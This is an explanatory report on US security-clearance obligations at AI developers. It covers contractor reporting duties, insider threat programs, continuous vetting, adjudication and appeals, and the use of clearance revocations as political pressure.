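*Reporting requirements*, a section of the NISPOM rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a company that is a contractor to report adverse information about any employee whom the government has found eligible for access. Adverse information is information suggesting that a cleared person may not be fit to protect secrets. The duty covers whatever comes to the company's attention, from any source. A complaint to human resources from an uncleared colleague can therefore lead to a report to the government, although the colleague had no duty to make one. An alert from the software that watches for unusual downloads of a lab's code can also lead to a report.

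Companies must also report suspicious contacts, including attempts by a person of any nationality to get unauthorized access to classified information or to draw information out of a cleared employee. A contact also counts if it suggests that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting the employee. The information sought doesn't have to be classified, so a company may have to report it if a stranger with an unconvincing cover story questions a cleared researcher about training methods.

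The duty to report to the FBI is the widest, because it isn't limited to cleared people, classified information or the buildings where classified work takes place. A contractor must promptly send the nearest field office a written report of "actual, probable, or possible" espionage, sabotage, terrorism or subversive activities at any of the contractor's locations. The contractor may phone first, but must follow up in writing whatever the FBI decides to do. It must also send a copy of the report to the agency that supervises it, usually DCSA.

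How far this goes at an AI developer depends on the meaning of espionage, which the reporting section doesn't define. Suppose an uncleared engineer copies model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for a foreign government. The weights aren't classified, but federal criminal law calls the theft of trade secrets for a foreign government "economic espionage", so a company would find it hard to argue that this isn't at least possible espionage. Taking the same files to a rival company in San Francisco would probably count only as theft under the rule.

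The company must tell the government when a cleared employee dies, leaves the company, or changes name or citizenship, and when anyone refuses to sign the SF 312. A developer that works as a subcontractor must also report signs that its prime contractor can't protect classified information, and the prime contractor must report the same about the developer.

### How a report travels

Suppose a cleared engineer sees a cleared colleague copy notes from a classified screen into a notebook and take the notebook home. She must report it, normally to the facility security officer (FSO). The company must have procedures that make its cleared employees aware of this duty. She can also go directly to the government, for example through the Defense Department's hotline or the FBI, which is sensible if the report concerns the FSO or the executive who appointed the FSO.

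A cleared employee can largely decide how much to include in a report about a colleague. SEAD 3's appendix lists what a report about a foreign bank account must contain, but it has no such list for reports about a colleague's refusal to follow rules, suspected mental illness or conduct that raises doubts.

The FSO then works out which of the company's duties apply. Notes taken home may have exposed classified information, so the Code of Federal Regulations requires the company to start a preliminary inquiry immediately. If the inquiry confirms a loss or a suspected compromise, the company promptly sends an initial report, then a final one when the investigation ends. The final report includes the full name and Social Security number of the person mainly responsible, any earlier compromises by that person and the disciplinary action. The company must also state whether the conduct was deliberate,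 negligent or part of a pattern of carelessness. If the facts point to possible espionage, the company also writes to the FBI.

Reports about a person's fitness go into DISS. Under SEAD 3, the agency that receives a report must analyze it, decide whether there is a potential threat to national security and take appropriate action. It can share the information with security, counterintelligence, insider threat and law enforcement officials. If the report could lead to the subject losing their eligibility, the agency also shares it with any other agency that has a direct interest, such as one that has given the person additional access. A report from an AI developer about a researcher who also works on an intelligence agency's program could therefore reach that agency.

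Neither SEAD 3 nor the reporting section of the NISPOM rule requires anyone to tell the subject about the report. The subject may first learn of it from an investigator's questions, or when the government formally moves to take away the clearance. If the agency decides the report doesn't matter, the subject may never find out.

A person who reports a colleague can stay anonymous, within limits. The Privacy Act generally lets people see government records about themselves, but an agency can withhold information that would reveal a source who was expressly promised confidentiality. The company must clearly mark any report that contains information given in confidence. Because the exemption depends on an express promise, an engineer who wants this protection should ask for it before she gives any details. The exemption covers only what the government releases. If four people work in a room and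 one reports another, the person reported can probably guess who did it.

### Rumor, defamation and former employees

A contractor may not make reports based on "rumor or innuendo". SEAD 3 doesn't put the same restriction on individuals, and the matters they report include "apparent or suspected" mental health issues. The FSO therefore has to decide which employee reports are only rumor. A first-hand account of strange behavior isn't a rumor, even if nobody knows the cause, but a story about someone's gambling that has passed through three people probably is. It makes sense for the company to look into such a story, and what it finds may be reportable.

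The Experts, a Navy subcontractor, failed to report concerns about Aaron Alexis, an employee with a Secret clearance who killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard on September 16, 2013. About six weeks before the shooting, while on a job in Rhode Island, he told police that he was hearing voices and that people were following him. The company briefly took him off the work and called his mother, who described earlier paranoia. The Defense Department's internal review found that the company then decided not to report the information because it regarded it as rumor and innuendo and worried about his privacy. The Navy's investigation concluded that Alexis would have lost his access if the company had reported the information properly.

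The shooting led to a wider review by the White House budget office in 2014, which called for clearer and broader reporting requirements across the government. *Personnel Security Underreporting*, a later PERSEREC study (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019), describes SEAD 3 as the response.

Companies have less reason to fear a lawsuit than The Experts may have assumed. In *Becker v. Philco* (1967), two employees of the electronics maker Philco sued the company for reporting to the government that they were suspected of compromising classified information. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled for Philco. Because the government had required the report, the court treated the company's privilege as absolute, so the employees couldn't overcome it by proving malice. The NISPOM rule cites the case for the principle that a contractor may not be liable for defamation over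 reports that the rule or its contracts require.

This protection covers what a company tells a federal agency, so an FSO who repeats the accusation to the whole research team can't rely on it. A report based purely on rumor is arguably unprotected, since the rule forbids such reports instead of requiring them. The Fourth Circuit covers Virginia, Maryland and their neighbors, so its decisions don't bind courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, although the rule also refers to "subsequent cases". The rule mentions only contractors as protected from liability, so an individual employee who reports a colleague would have to rely on other law.

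A lab's duty to report adverse information about an employee continues after the employee leaves. If the lab discovers in May that an engineer who left in April mishandled classified files, it must still report the mishandling. AI researchers change employers often, and if a rival lab has since sponsored the engineer's clearance, the report could delay or end the engineer's classified work there. A lab that resented the departure would have a motive to exaggerate, and the privilege in *Becker* would make it difficult for the engineer to sue for defamation.

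### Withdrawing from classified work

Employees can stop doing classified work, but the Code of Federal Regulations requires a contractor to tell the government when an employee no longer wants access to classified information or no longer wants to be considered for eligibility. The contractor must include the employee's reason.

A welder who gives up access to classified information is likely to do so because of a new job or a dislike of paperwork, but an employee of an AI developer may have a moral or political objection. If a cleared alignment researcher on OpenAI's work for the Department of War gives up access because of how the department uses the model, OpenAI must report that reason to the government. The rule doesn't classify withdrawal as adverse information, penalize it, or specify how detailed the reason must be. "Personal reasons" might be enough if that is all the employee has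 told the company.

The phrase "no longer wishes to be processed" doesn't cover someone who turns down sponsorship before processing begins, and it doesn't clearly cover a cleared researcher who declines one classified project but keeps access for another. Employees with doubts about military work would therefore be better off settling them before they fill in the SF-86.

### Insider threat programs

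A company with a facility clearance must also have a program to detect threats from its own staff. DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter ISL 2026-01* (2026) collects the minimum standards for these insider threat programs, which come from an executive order and a presidential memorandum. The company must have a written plan and appoint a senior official to run the program. This official must be a US citizen and an employee, with a clearance at the same level as the company's. The FSO can also serve as this official, but an FSO who doesn't must be an integral member of the program's team.

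A cleared company's insider threat program must be able to gather, combine and report relevant signs of an insider threat. DCSA checks whether it does, and the company must cover the program in its annual self-inspection. Everyone with a clearance must take insider threat training before they first access classified information and every year after that, while the people who run the program take a more specialized course once. A corporate family can share one program and one senior official, but each cleared company in the family must appoint that official separately. A shared program could suit SpaceX and xAI.

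AI developers have their own reasons to monitor staff, chiefly the risk that someone will steal model weights. If a lab's monitoring flags odd behavior by an uncleared researcher, the lab can usually handle it privately, but if the researcher is cleared, the alert may be adverse information that the lab has to report to the government. A later section discusses how much the government could learn about a lab from such reports.

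### The listening device at OpenAI

A criminal case from October 2026 falls mostly outside the employee's duty to report but within the company's. On September 30, OpenAI found a recording device in a USB port behind a conference room television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on October 9, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI fired him and said it had referred the matter to the FBI and had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

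Executives also used the room to brief government officials, according to a prosecution memo described in ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). Prosecutors alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan, who replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested.

These are allegations, and the link to the Saudi state is disputed. In November a judge granted him $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence that he had spied for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. In early December prosecutors were seeking to revoke his release, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

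The published accounts don't indicate that Alfozan was cleared. As a Saudi citizen, he could have had at most a limited access authorization, the narrow exception for foreigners. Without one, he wasn't a covered individual, so a cleared colleague who saw him reaching behind the television would have had no duty under F.3 to report him. He also had no duty to report his own messages with the royal. A cleared American who exchanged the same messages would probably have had to report them.

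A cleared company that found such a device would have to report it to the FBI in writing, notify DCSA and send DCSA a copy of the report. It would have to do this even if it didn't yet know who had planted the device or why, because the duty covers possible espionage, and a hidden recorder in a room where executives brief officials surely qualifies. The duty covers every company location, including an ordinary conference room.

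Other reports would depend on facts that aren't public. If someone had discussed classified information in the room, the company would have to investigate a possible compromise, and holding the conversation there would have been a violation. If the person who planted the device was after classified information, the rule on suspicious contacts would apply. If that person held any kind of eligibility, the company would have to report adverse information about them and report again when it fired them. OpenAI's statement establishes that the company went to the FBI, but it isn't publicly known whether it did so in writing or whether DCSA got a copy.

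### Whether people report

PERSEREC has studied for decades whether people report their colleagues, and its findings are discouraging. For their 2003 study, Wood and Marshall-Mies interviewed 45 security officials and managers at 20 agencies, held focus groups with supervisors and employees, and reviewed earlier research. They concluded that people seldom report colleagues on their own initiative, except for serious breaches of security.

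One of the earlier studies examined a random sample of 4,721 files from four agencies' periodic reinvestigations of people with high-level clearances. Interviews with co-workers produced information relevant to the person's fitness in only 1 to 3 percent of cases, and interviews with supervisors in 2 to 5 percent. Investigators rarely interviewed former spouses, but those interviews produced such information in 16 to 29 percent of cases.

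These numbers don't directly measure how often co-workers stay silent. Most cleared people have no serious problem for a co-worker to mention, and former spouses know more and have less reason to be kind. Another study that Wood and Marshall-Mies reviewed partly avoids this difficulty because it covered 864 people who lost their clearances in one year, all of whom had something to find. Co-workers still supplied no more than about 1 percent of the damaging information. Among contractors, supervisors supplied 5 percent and the subjects' own admissions supplied 19 percent.

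In 2019, Dickerhoof and colleagues instead started from serious events that some part of the Defense Department already knew about and checked whether the clearance database at the time, DISS's predecessor, contained a matching report. They counted a match only if the report was of a relevant type and, for most events, came within one, two or six months. The ranges in the table reflect these different windows and types.

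| Known event | Share with no matching report |
|---|---|
| Alleged sexual assaults | 82–92% |
| Army criminal investigations | 66–73% |
| Positive military drug tests | 91–98% |
| Arrests | 86–93% |
| Arrest warrants | 86–96% |
| Protection orders | 86–95% |
| Discharges for alcoholism | 81–99% |
| Discharges for drugs | 65–99% |
| Discharges for criminal misconduct | 80–99% |

The study measured missing records, and records were often missing for reasons other than a co-worker's silence. A laboratory sends a positive drug test to the person's commander within six days, so when no report follows, the commander or the security office has failed to file it. The strict matching probably also missed some reports that officials had filed late or under another heading. Even so, the lowest figure is 65 percent, for events that require no judgment about whether they matter. The results apply only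 loosely to AI developers, since fewer than 4 percent of the roughly 200,000 people in the sample were contractors. They do suggest that an AI developer's FSO can fail to report an event even if employees speak up.

The Jack Teixeira case provides more direct evidence about co-workers. Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group. The Air Force inspector general's report, released in December 2023, found that several people in his unit knew he had been looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job. Some of them held back the full details because they feared that security officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that if any of these people had come forward, the leaks would probably have ended several months sooner. The Air Force disciplined 15 people. Such investigations only follow disasters, though,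 and nobody counts how often a colleague's odd curiosity turns out to be harmless.

People give fairly consistent reasons for not reporting. In the 2003 focus groups, participants feared that reporting would harm a colleague or themselves, and many couldn't see what a personal problem had to do with national security. ODNI's *Personnel Security* acknowledges that having to make judgment calls often leads people to report nothing. In a 2019 study, experts told PERSEREC that the policy should be clearer and the training should use realistic scenarios. Some thought too few people faced consequences for failing to report.

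### Harm prevented and trust lost

The argument for the duty is that colleagues can see things that record checks can't. Jonathan Pollard, a Navy intelligence analyst who spied for Israel, came under investigation after a co-worker saw him carry a package of Top Secret material out of the building on a Friday afternoon. Colleagues of Jerry Whitworth, a member of a Soviet spy ring in the Navy, knew that he took classified papers home, but they assumed he was catching up on work and didn't report him, so the ring continued. Wood and Marshall-Mies, who describe both cases, found that the managers and employees they spoke to considered the requirement reasonable and wanted to keep it.

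In the same interviews, one manager objected to the pressure to report teammates, saying "Big Brother is not the American way." A supervisor didn't want to "play God" with people's private troubles. Asking employees to watch each other can lead them to hide their problems, which makes the team harder to protect. This effect might be weaker at an AI developer than at a defense contractor, since only a few colleagues are covered and a researcher who loses a clearance can often go back to unclassified work. But it might be stronger within the small cleared teams, because the same few people depend on each other every day.

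The most serious worry is that the duty to report may discourage people from getting treatment. Someone who drinks too much may avoid a clinic if a colleague could report them for being there. Wood and Marshall-Mies thought that confusion about what follows a report might make employees reluctant to seek help, but they had no figures on how many had avoided it. Staying silent can also hurt the person with the problem. Jeffrey Carney, a convicted spy, said from prison that he wished someone had told a supervisor he had a problem, because it might have stopped him for a while.

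The Nuclear Regulatory Commission encourages people to get help and, to reduce their fear of doing so, points out that treatment doesn't automatically count against them. Its employees don't have to report a visit to the employee assistance program if the program only assesses them or refers them elsewhere. But the commission's list of things to report about other people includes treatment for a mental illness that may seriously impair judgment, which somewhat undermines that encouragement.

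Wood and Marshall-Mies proposed a better division, in which people would have to report only a short list of serious security behavior, with confidentiality for those who reported it, and supervisors would refer people with personal problems to assistance programs. Their evidence supports this, because people said they would report security breaches but mostly didn't report drinking, debt or depression. When ODNI wrote SEAD 3 13 years later, it put both kinds of conduct on the same mandatory list. An AI developer can't shorten that list for its cleared staff, but it can offer them confidential counseling and explain in training that SEAD 3 doesn't require them to report a colleague just for seeing a therapist.

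## Continuous vetting and how a clearance is lost

Employees often fail to report themselves or their colleagues, so the government also uses continuous vetting. Computers repeatedly check records on everyone who holds a clearance, and officials investigate when a check finds something worrying. Few of these alerts lead to someone losing their clearance.

### Enrollment and consent

DCSA uses the SF-86 questionnaire to enroll cleared employees in continuous vetting, with no separate application. When employees fill it in, they also sign releases that let investigators obtain their records. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), guidance for contractors dated April 22, requires a new questionnaire from anyone who has no questionnaire date in DISS. Executive Order 12968 requires employees to consent in writing to searches of their financial, credit and foreign travel records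 as a condition of access, and this consent lasts until three years after access ends. Employees who refuse to sign can't have a clearance.

Enrollment in continuous vetting requires a sponsor. In April 2026 DCSA added an "unenrolled" status to DISS for people who lose their affiliation with a security office. A researcher who leaves a lab for a startup without classified work should therefore drop out of the checks, and return if another company sponsors them. DCSA can't always see whether an intelligence agency has already enrolled someone, such as a former intelligence officer, and if it can't, it asks for a new questionnaire.

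### Which records the government checks

ODNI's *Continuous Evaluation Records* (2024) contains the most complete official list. It is a notice about a government database, and the Privacy Act requires ODNI to publish it. The system stores each person's Social Security number, addresses, passport details, and personal email addresses and phone numbers, and compares them with outside records. The examples in the table are unofficial.

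| Source in ODNI's list | What it might show about a lab employee |
|---|---|
| Government financial databases | A bank's report of a suspicious transfer |
| Government law enforcement databases | An arrest or a warrant |
| Government terrorism databases | A name that matches a watchlist entry |
| Government foreign travel databases | A trip to Singapore that the employee never reported |
| Government clearance records | Another agency's decision to suspend the employee's access |
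| Commercial public records (civil, criminal and tax) | A lawsuit by a former employer, or a tax lien |
| Credit bureaus | A loan four months overdue |
| Vetting records, such as surveys | An answer that contradicts an earlier questionnaire |

A person's vetting file can hold much more than this. A Department of Defense privacy notice lists mental health history, income tax information, school conduct records and the contact details of relatives and associates. Much of this information comes from questionnaires and investigators' interviews.

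None of these lists includes the employer's own systems, so the government can't learn through continuous vetting that a researcher copied model weights or complained in a company chat about a military contract. If the lab's monitoring finds such a copy, the government learns about it only if the lab reports it.

A cleared researcher who sells several million dollars of stock in a tender offer normally doesn't have to report the gain. But if the researcher then wires much of the money abroad, a bank might report the transfer as suspicious, and that report could lead to an alert even though the transfer was legal.

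Accounts conflict on whether the system checks social media. In October 2021, Nextgov's *DOD Now Continuously Monitoring Clearance Holders’ Credit and Criminal Records* reported that the system already checked public posts. The same month, Route Fifty's *DOD launches 'continuous vetting'* described social media only as a possible addition. DCSA's current description, *Continuous Vetting*, lists terrorism, foreign travel, financial activity, crime, credit, public records and eligibility, but not social media. ODNI's notice mentions "providers of aggregated public source data", a phrase broad enough to cover social media.

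ODNI's Security Executive Agent Directive 5, from 2016, allows investigators to use public social media in background investigations, but they can't ask for passwords or send a friend request to see private posts. Once an investigation is open, an investigator can therefore read a cleared researcher's public arguments about AI policy, even if no computer is scanning for them.

### Arrest notices from the FBI

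An ordinary fingerprint check shows a person's criminal record as of that day. Under its Rap Back service, the FBI keeps the fingerprints and sends a notice when the record changes. DCSA (2026) announced in February that it was extending the service to contractors in three phases.

The first phase, which was due to begin on April 1, 2026, covers people whose fingerprints DCSA has had on file since May 2018. The second covers those whose prints have been with the FBI since June 2010. The last covers everyone else, and their employers may have to pay for new fingerprints. Most cleared employees of AI developers got their clearances in the last few years, so the first phase probably includes most of them.

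Rap Back requires less consent than the searches of financial records. The FSO must give every cleared employee an FBI notice about the service and keep a record of doing so, but the employee doesn't have to sign the notice. Rap Back covers only what reaches the FBI's files. An arrest in another country may never appear there, so the employee's own report may be the only way the government learns of it.

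### From alert to decision

Suppose police in Oakland arrest a cleared researcher for drunk driving and take her fingerprints. The FBI matches the prints and notifies DCSA, whose system produces an alert. DCSA first assesses whether the alert is valid and worth investigating. Automated checks can confuse two people with the same name, and Route Fifty reported in 2021 that human analysts were needed to sort out false hits.

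If the alert is valid, investigators gather the facts, for instance by getting the court file and interviewing the researcher. Adjudicators, the officials who decide on eligibility, then review the case. They may leave her clearance alone, work with her on the problem, or move to suspend or revoke her eligibility.

DCSA wants AI to do some of the routine work in background checks. An official quoted in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described using it for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human.

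The researcher would be better off if she had told her FSO about the arrest before the alert. An official quoted in the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting* said the government would rather know about an incident before the system flags it. A prompt report would have removed any suspicion that she was hiding the arrest, though it wouldn't have excused the drunk driving.

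An alert shows only that a record matched a person and met some threshold for review. It doesn't prove that the record is accurate, that the person broke a rule, or that secrets are at risk. A lack of alerts doesn't prove much either, because photographing a classified screen leaves no trace in a credit report.

### What the employer sees

An employer sees relatively little of this process.

| Stage | What the employer sees | What the government sees |
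|---|---|---|
| Enrollment | The employee's status in DISS and the date of the last questionnaire | The results of the record checks |
| Alert and triage | Often nothing, unless DCSA asks the FSO for help | The record behind the alert and DCSA's assessment of it |
| Investigation | What the employee, or an investigator who visits, chooses to tell it | Interviews, court files, and financial and medical records |
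| Decision | Any change in the employee's eligibility | The evidence and the reasons |

*Federal Workforce* (2025), a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated that 35 percent of contractors (with a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points) had at least some difficulty getting information about investigations that followed alerts. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reported that open alerts had also kept some employees from moving to new positions or programs. An industry representative urged DCSA to give expected processing times and to involve FSOs in resolving alerts.

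DCSA may soon reduce the FSO's role further. Early in 2026 it launched an online portal where cleared people can track their cases, and it planned to add self-reporting and questionnaire updates by September. An attendee at a March meeting on industrial security complained that this would cut FSOs out of the process, although companies must still report adverse information about their staff. DCSA had not yet answered, according to the minutes (NISPPAC, 2026). A direct channel would let a researcher at an AI developer tell the government about a debt or a romantic relationship without first telling a colleague.

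The employee may be unable to see the whole record, because ODNI has exempted its database from some of the Privacy Act's rules on access and correction. ODNI can share the records with intelligence agencies for counterintelligence, and with police or foreign authorities if the records suggest a crime. An investigator who questions the employee's manager can reveal the inquiry's subject and purpose as far as necessary to get the information.

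### What changed in 2026

Until recently, the government reinvestigated cleared people on a schedule. In 2017 the interval was about ten years for Secret and six for Top Secret, according to Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article for a job board. DCSA (2026) announced on May 19 that contractor staff no longer need these reinvestigations. Whatever their level of eligibility, they must instead submit an updated questionnaire every five years, counted from the date of their last one.

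An employee with a Secret clearance therefore fills out the form about twice as often as before, though submitting it does not automatically lead to a full investigation. The government is also replacing the SF-86 with a simpler Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, but the change has barely begun. Agencies collected just over 300 of the new forms between April and June, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of vetting reform.

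Executive Order 12968 still requires periodic reinvestigations. As Jones explains, ODNI and the government's personnel office decided in 2020 that enrollment in a continuous vetting program that meets their standards satisfies the requirement. This allowed officials to abandon the old schedule without a new executive order. Agencies scheduled 7,716 reinvestigations in the second quarter of fiscal 2025 and only 73 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. They now use reinvestigations mainly to resolve serious problems found through continuous vetting.

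The system is only partly built. Its first versions checked criminal and terrorism records, and the current version (maturity state 1.5) added checks for suspicious financial activity and foreign travel, according to DCSA (2022). It now covers everyone with a clearance. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027, as the expected date for version 2.0.

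The 2028 date for version 2.0 looks optimistic. It depends on a new computer system, National Background Investigation Services, which the Pentagon began building in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. Jones puts the current target at fiscal 2027 and the projected further cost at $2.2 billion through 2031. Such delays led the council to rate progress on its risk management goal, which includes continuous vetting, as "Poor."

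### How many people and alerts

Jamison reported that about 948,000 industry employees were enrolled in continuous vetting by September 2026, roughly a quarter of all enrollees. DCSA doesn't publish a separate figure for AI developers.

Alert numbers are less certain. Jones cites a GAO finding that alerts requiring review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025. Measuring from an official chart, Jones found that they peaked near 125,000 in the next quarter and then fell, for reasons nobody has explained, to about 50,000 and 53,000 in the first two quarters of fiscal 2026.

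The Performance Accountability Council calls these actionable alerts, meaning that neither the person nor anyone else had already reported the matter. The council promises to give their share of all alerts, but the bars on its chart have no figures, so the exact share isn't public. It says only that the system keeps finding useful information the government didn't know.

Actionable alerts are rare for any one person. Jones gives a rate of 1.13 new ones per quarter for every hundred people enrolled, which would mean about nine a year at a lab with 200 cleared employees. The lab's actual number could be higher or lower, because the rate also covers people without clearances, whom the government checks less thoroughly.

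Jamison reported that the Department of Homeland Security rated 92 percent of its alerts low risk, 6 percent medium and 2 percent high. Its average review took 13 days. Slides from the March NISPPAC meeting show averages of 15 to 71 days for different parts of the department. These figures come from a different workforce and don't show how long an AI researcher would wait for DCSA.

DCSA's backlog of investigations into continuous vetting alerts tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. DCSA has also had trouble contacting some of the people who set off alerts. Continuous vetting can find problems sooner than the old system, which left years between investigations, but it risks resolving them slowly. A researcher with an innocent explanation may have to wait months to give it, and the investigation of someone who really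 is a risk may be delayed just as long.

### The grounds for losing a clearance

Adjudicators apply the 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which has been in force since June 2017. The guidelines cover subjects such as debt, drugs, crime, allegiance and the handling of protected information. Adjudicators must consider the whole person, including how serious and recent the conduct was and whether it is likely to happen again. If they still have doubts, they must decide in favor of national security.

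The guideline on personal conduct is mainly about honesty and judgment. It covers deliberate omissions from a questionnaire, lies to an investigator, and conduct that could expose someone to blackmail. A person who refuses to answer an investigator's relevant questions will normally lose the clearance. Correcting an omission promptly and in good faith, before being confronted, counts in the employee's favor.

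The foreign influence guideline covers relatives, friends, business partners and property abroad. Adjudicators consider whether a foreign tie, which isn't disqualifying in itself, creates a heightened risk that someone could exploit or pressure the employee, and they consider which country is involved. They would probably be concerned about a brother who works at a state laboratory in Beijing, but are unlikely to give much weight to one who teaches music in Toronto.

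The same guideline also refers to conflicts over "sensitive information or technology", which could arguably include an AI developer's unclassified research. If so, a researcher's close friendship with someone who works for a foreign competitor would be relevant, even if the friend has no interest in classified work. Adjudicators have to weigh such ties against the researcher's loyalties in the United States, and prompt compliance with reporting rules helps the researcher's case. Hiding a relationship with a foreign national adds an issue under personal conduct to the one raised by the relationship itself.

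### Statement of reasons, hearing and appeal

If adjudicators can't approve someone's continued eligibility, the government sends the person a statement of reasons, which lists its allegations under each guideline. For contractors, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), which reports to the Pentagon's general counsel, checks the statement before it is sent. DOHA's director told the NISPPAC meeting that the office had reviewed 1,024 statements in the past year and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate.

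This is a small number compared with the 948,000 enrolled employees, and some of the statements concerned applicants who had never held a clearance. The director also said that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably. That figure includes many people with nothing in their records, so it doesn't show the chances of a favorable outcome for someone who has received a statement of reasons.

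Under the Pentagon's Directive 5220.6, a contractor employee has 20 days to answer under oath, admitting or denying each allegation. The employee can ask for a hearing or let a judge decide from the written record. At a hearing, a government lawyer must prove the facts that the employee disputes. The employee can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's witnesses. The employee must then show that keeping the clearance is clearly consistent with the national interest.

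Either side can appeal within 15 days to DOHA's Appeal Board, which looks for errors in the judge's decision and accepts no new evidence. An employee who loses must generally wait a year before applying again. DOHA publishes its decisions without names, but colleagues at a small lab might recognize someone from details about their job and family.

Contractor employees have these rights because of a case much like one that could arise at an AI developer. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), an aeronautical engineer lost his job at a private company after the Navy revoked his clearance based on statements by people he could not question. The Supreme Court ruled that neither the president nor Congress had authorized this procedure. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which gave contractor employees the right to a hearing.

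An employee who loses SCI access has no right to a DOHA hearing and must appeal to the intelligence agency concerned. A researcher on an intelligence project could therefore have less protection against losing SCI access than a colleague has against losing an ordinary Top Secret clearance. The head of an agency can also skip the usual procedures if they would endanger national security.

The government can suspend a clearance before any hearing if it has a reasonable basis to think continued access poses an imminent threat. The lab must then stop the employee's access at once. A suspension can keep someone off a project for as long as the case lasts, even though it isn't a finding of guilt.

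The employer can also affect whether the case continues. The government usually stops the proceedings if the employee no longer needs access, unless a hearing has begun or a judge has already decided. An employee with a suspended clearance can ask in writing for the case to continue. A lab that moves a researcher off classified work as soon as trouble starts may therefore end the case before the researcher has a chance to clear their name. The allegations can come up again when another company sponsors the researcher for a clearance.

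### False statements

An employee who fails to make a required report can lose the clearance, but the failure isn't normally a crime in itself. Lying can be a crime under Section 1001 of the federal criminal code, which sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for knowingly and willfully making a materially false statement in a matter within the government's jurisdiction. The SF-86 includes a warning to applicants about this law. Courts have also applied it to false statements made to private companies in federal matters, so a lie to an FSO could be a crime if it concerns a report meant for DCSA.

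The five-year questionnaire makes old omissions riskier. If a researcher never reported a relationship that began in the second year of her clearance, she has to either disclose it late on the next form or leave it out. Deliberately omitting it could be a new offense. An honest mistake isn't a crime under Section 1001, because prosecutors must prove that the person knew the statement was false.

### What courts will review

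An employee who loses the appeal can rarely get a court to reconsider the decision. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a worker at one of its submarine bases, because of his criminal record and past drinking problems, then removed him from his job. He appealed to the board that reviews the dismissal of federal employees.

The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board could not review the reasons for the Navy's decision. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance. He reasoned that deciding whom to trust with secrets means predicting their behavior, and that outsiders are poorly placed to judge such predictions. He based the executive branch's authority largely on the president's role as commander in chief. Under the ruling, Congress could still provide for more review.

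Lower courts have applied *Egan* well beyond the Merit Systems Protection Board, and they generally refuse to review whether a person is a security risk. They are more willing to consider whether an agency followed its own rules. Constitutional claims are the hardest to classify. In *Webster v. Doe*, decided a few months after *Egan*, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly ruled them out. But that case concerned his dismissal, and judges still disagree about how far it applies to clearances.

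An AI researcher at a private lab has even fewer ways to challenge a dismissal than Egan had. The federal dismissal board doesn't hear cases from private employees, and employers in California can fire most workers for any reason that isn't illegal. If a lab dismisses someone for losing a clearance, the dispute is likely to be mainly about the employment contract.

### What happens to the job

Losing a clearance usually harms a researcher at an AI developer less than an engineer at a company that does only classified work, because the developer has plenty of unclassified work and may want to keep the researcher. An employee whose job is to support classified customers has fewer options. For example, Anthropic's national security solutions architects must hold a TS/SCI clearance, so one who lost it could not stay in that role.

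Losing a clearance has the greatest consequences for officials whose clearances the company itself needs. If an FSO or a senior management official loses eligibility, the lab must replace that person or risk its facility clearance, and with it every classified contract. An employee may also be turned down for future jobs, because the SF-86 asks about past denials and revocations, and other agencies can see them. The employee could also lose unvested shares if they depend on staying in the job.

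The lab can take an employee off a classified project for its own reasons, but only the government can revoke the employee's eligibility. In a dispute, a researcher whom the lab has merely reassigned can truthfully say that the government never revoked their clearance.

### Clearances as a means of pressure

In 2025 President Trump bypassed the usual process and ordered that people who had opposed or criticized him lose their clearances. On April 9 he signed a memorandum about Chris Krebs, who had run the federal cybersecurity agency CISA until Trump fired him in November 2020 for publicly vouching for the security of that year's election. By 2025 Krebs was an executive at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne.

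The memorandum revoked any clearance Krebs held. It also suspended the clearances of people at organizations associated with him, including SentinelOne, while officials reviewed whether those clearances were in the national interest, and it ordered an investigation of his time in government. The White House accused him of abusing his office to censor conservative opinions and of wrongly denying that the election was stolen, although courts and audits had found no fraud that could have changed the result. The memorandum contained no accusations against any other SentinelOne employee.

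SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week after the order, saying he wanted to fight it outside the company. The Department of Homeland Security later confirmed that he was under investigation. It is unclear how the review of the SentinelOne clearances ended.

Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer who represents whistleblowers, had represented the intelligence officer whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. In March 2025 a presidential memorandum removed access to classified information from Zaid and more than a dozen others, including former President Biden, on the grounds that their access was no longer in the national interest. Zaid needed his clearance to represent some of his clients, and he sued in May.

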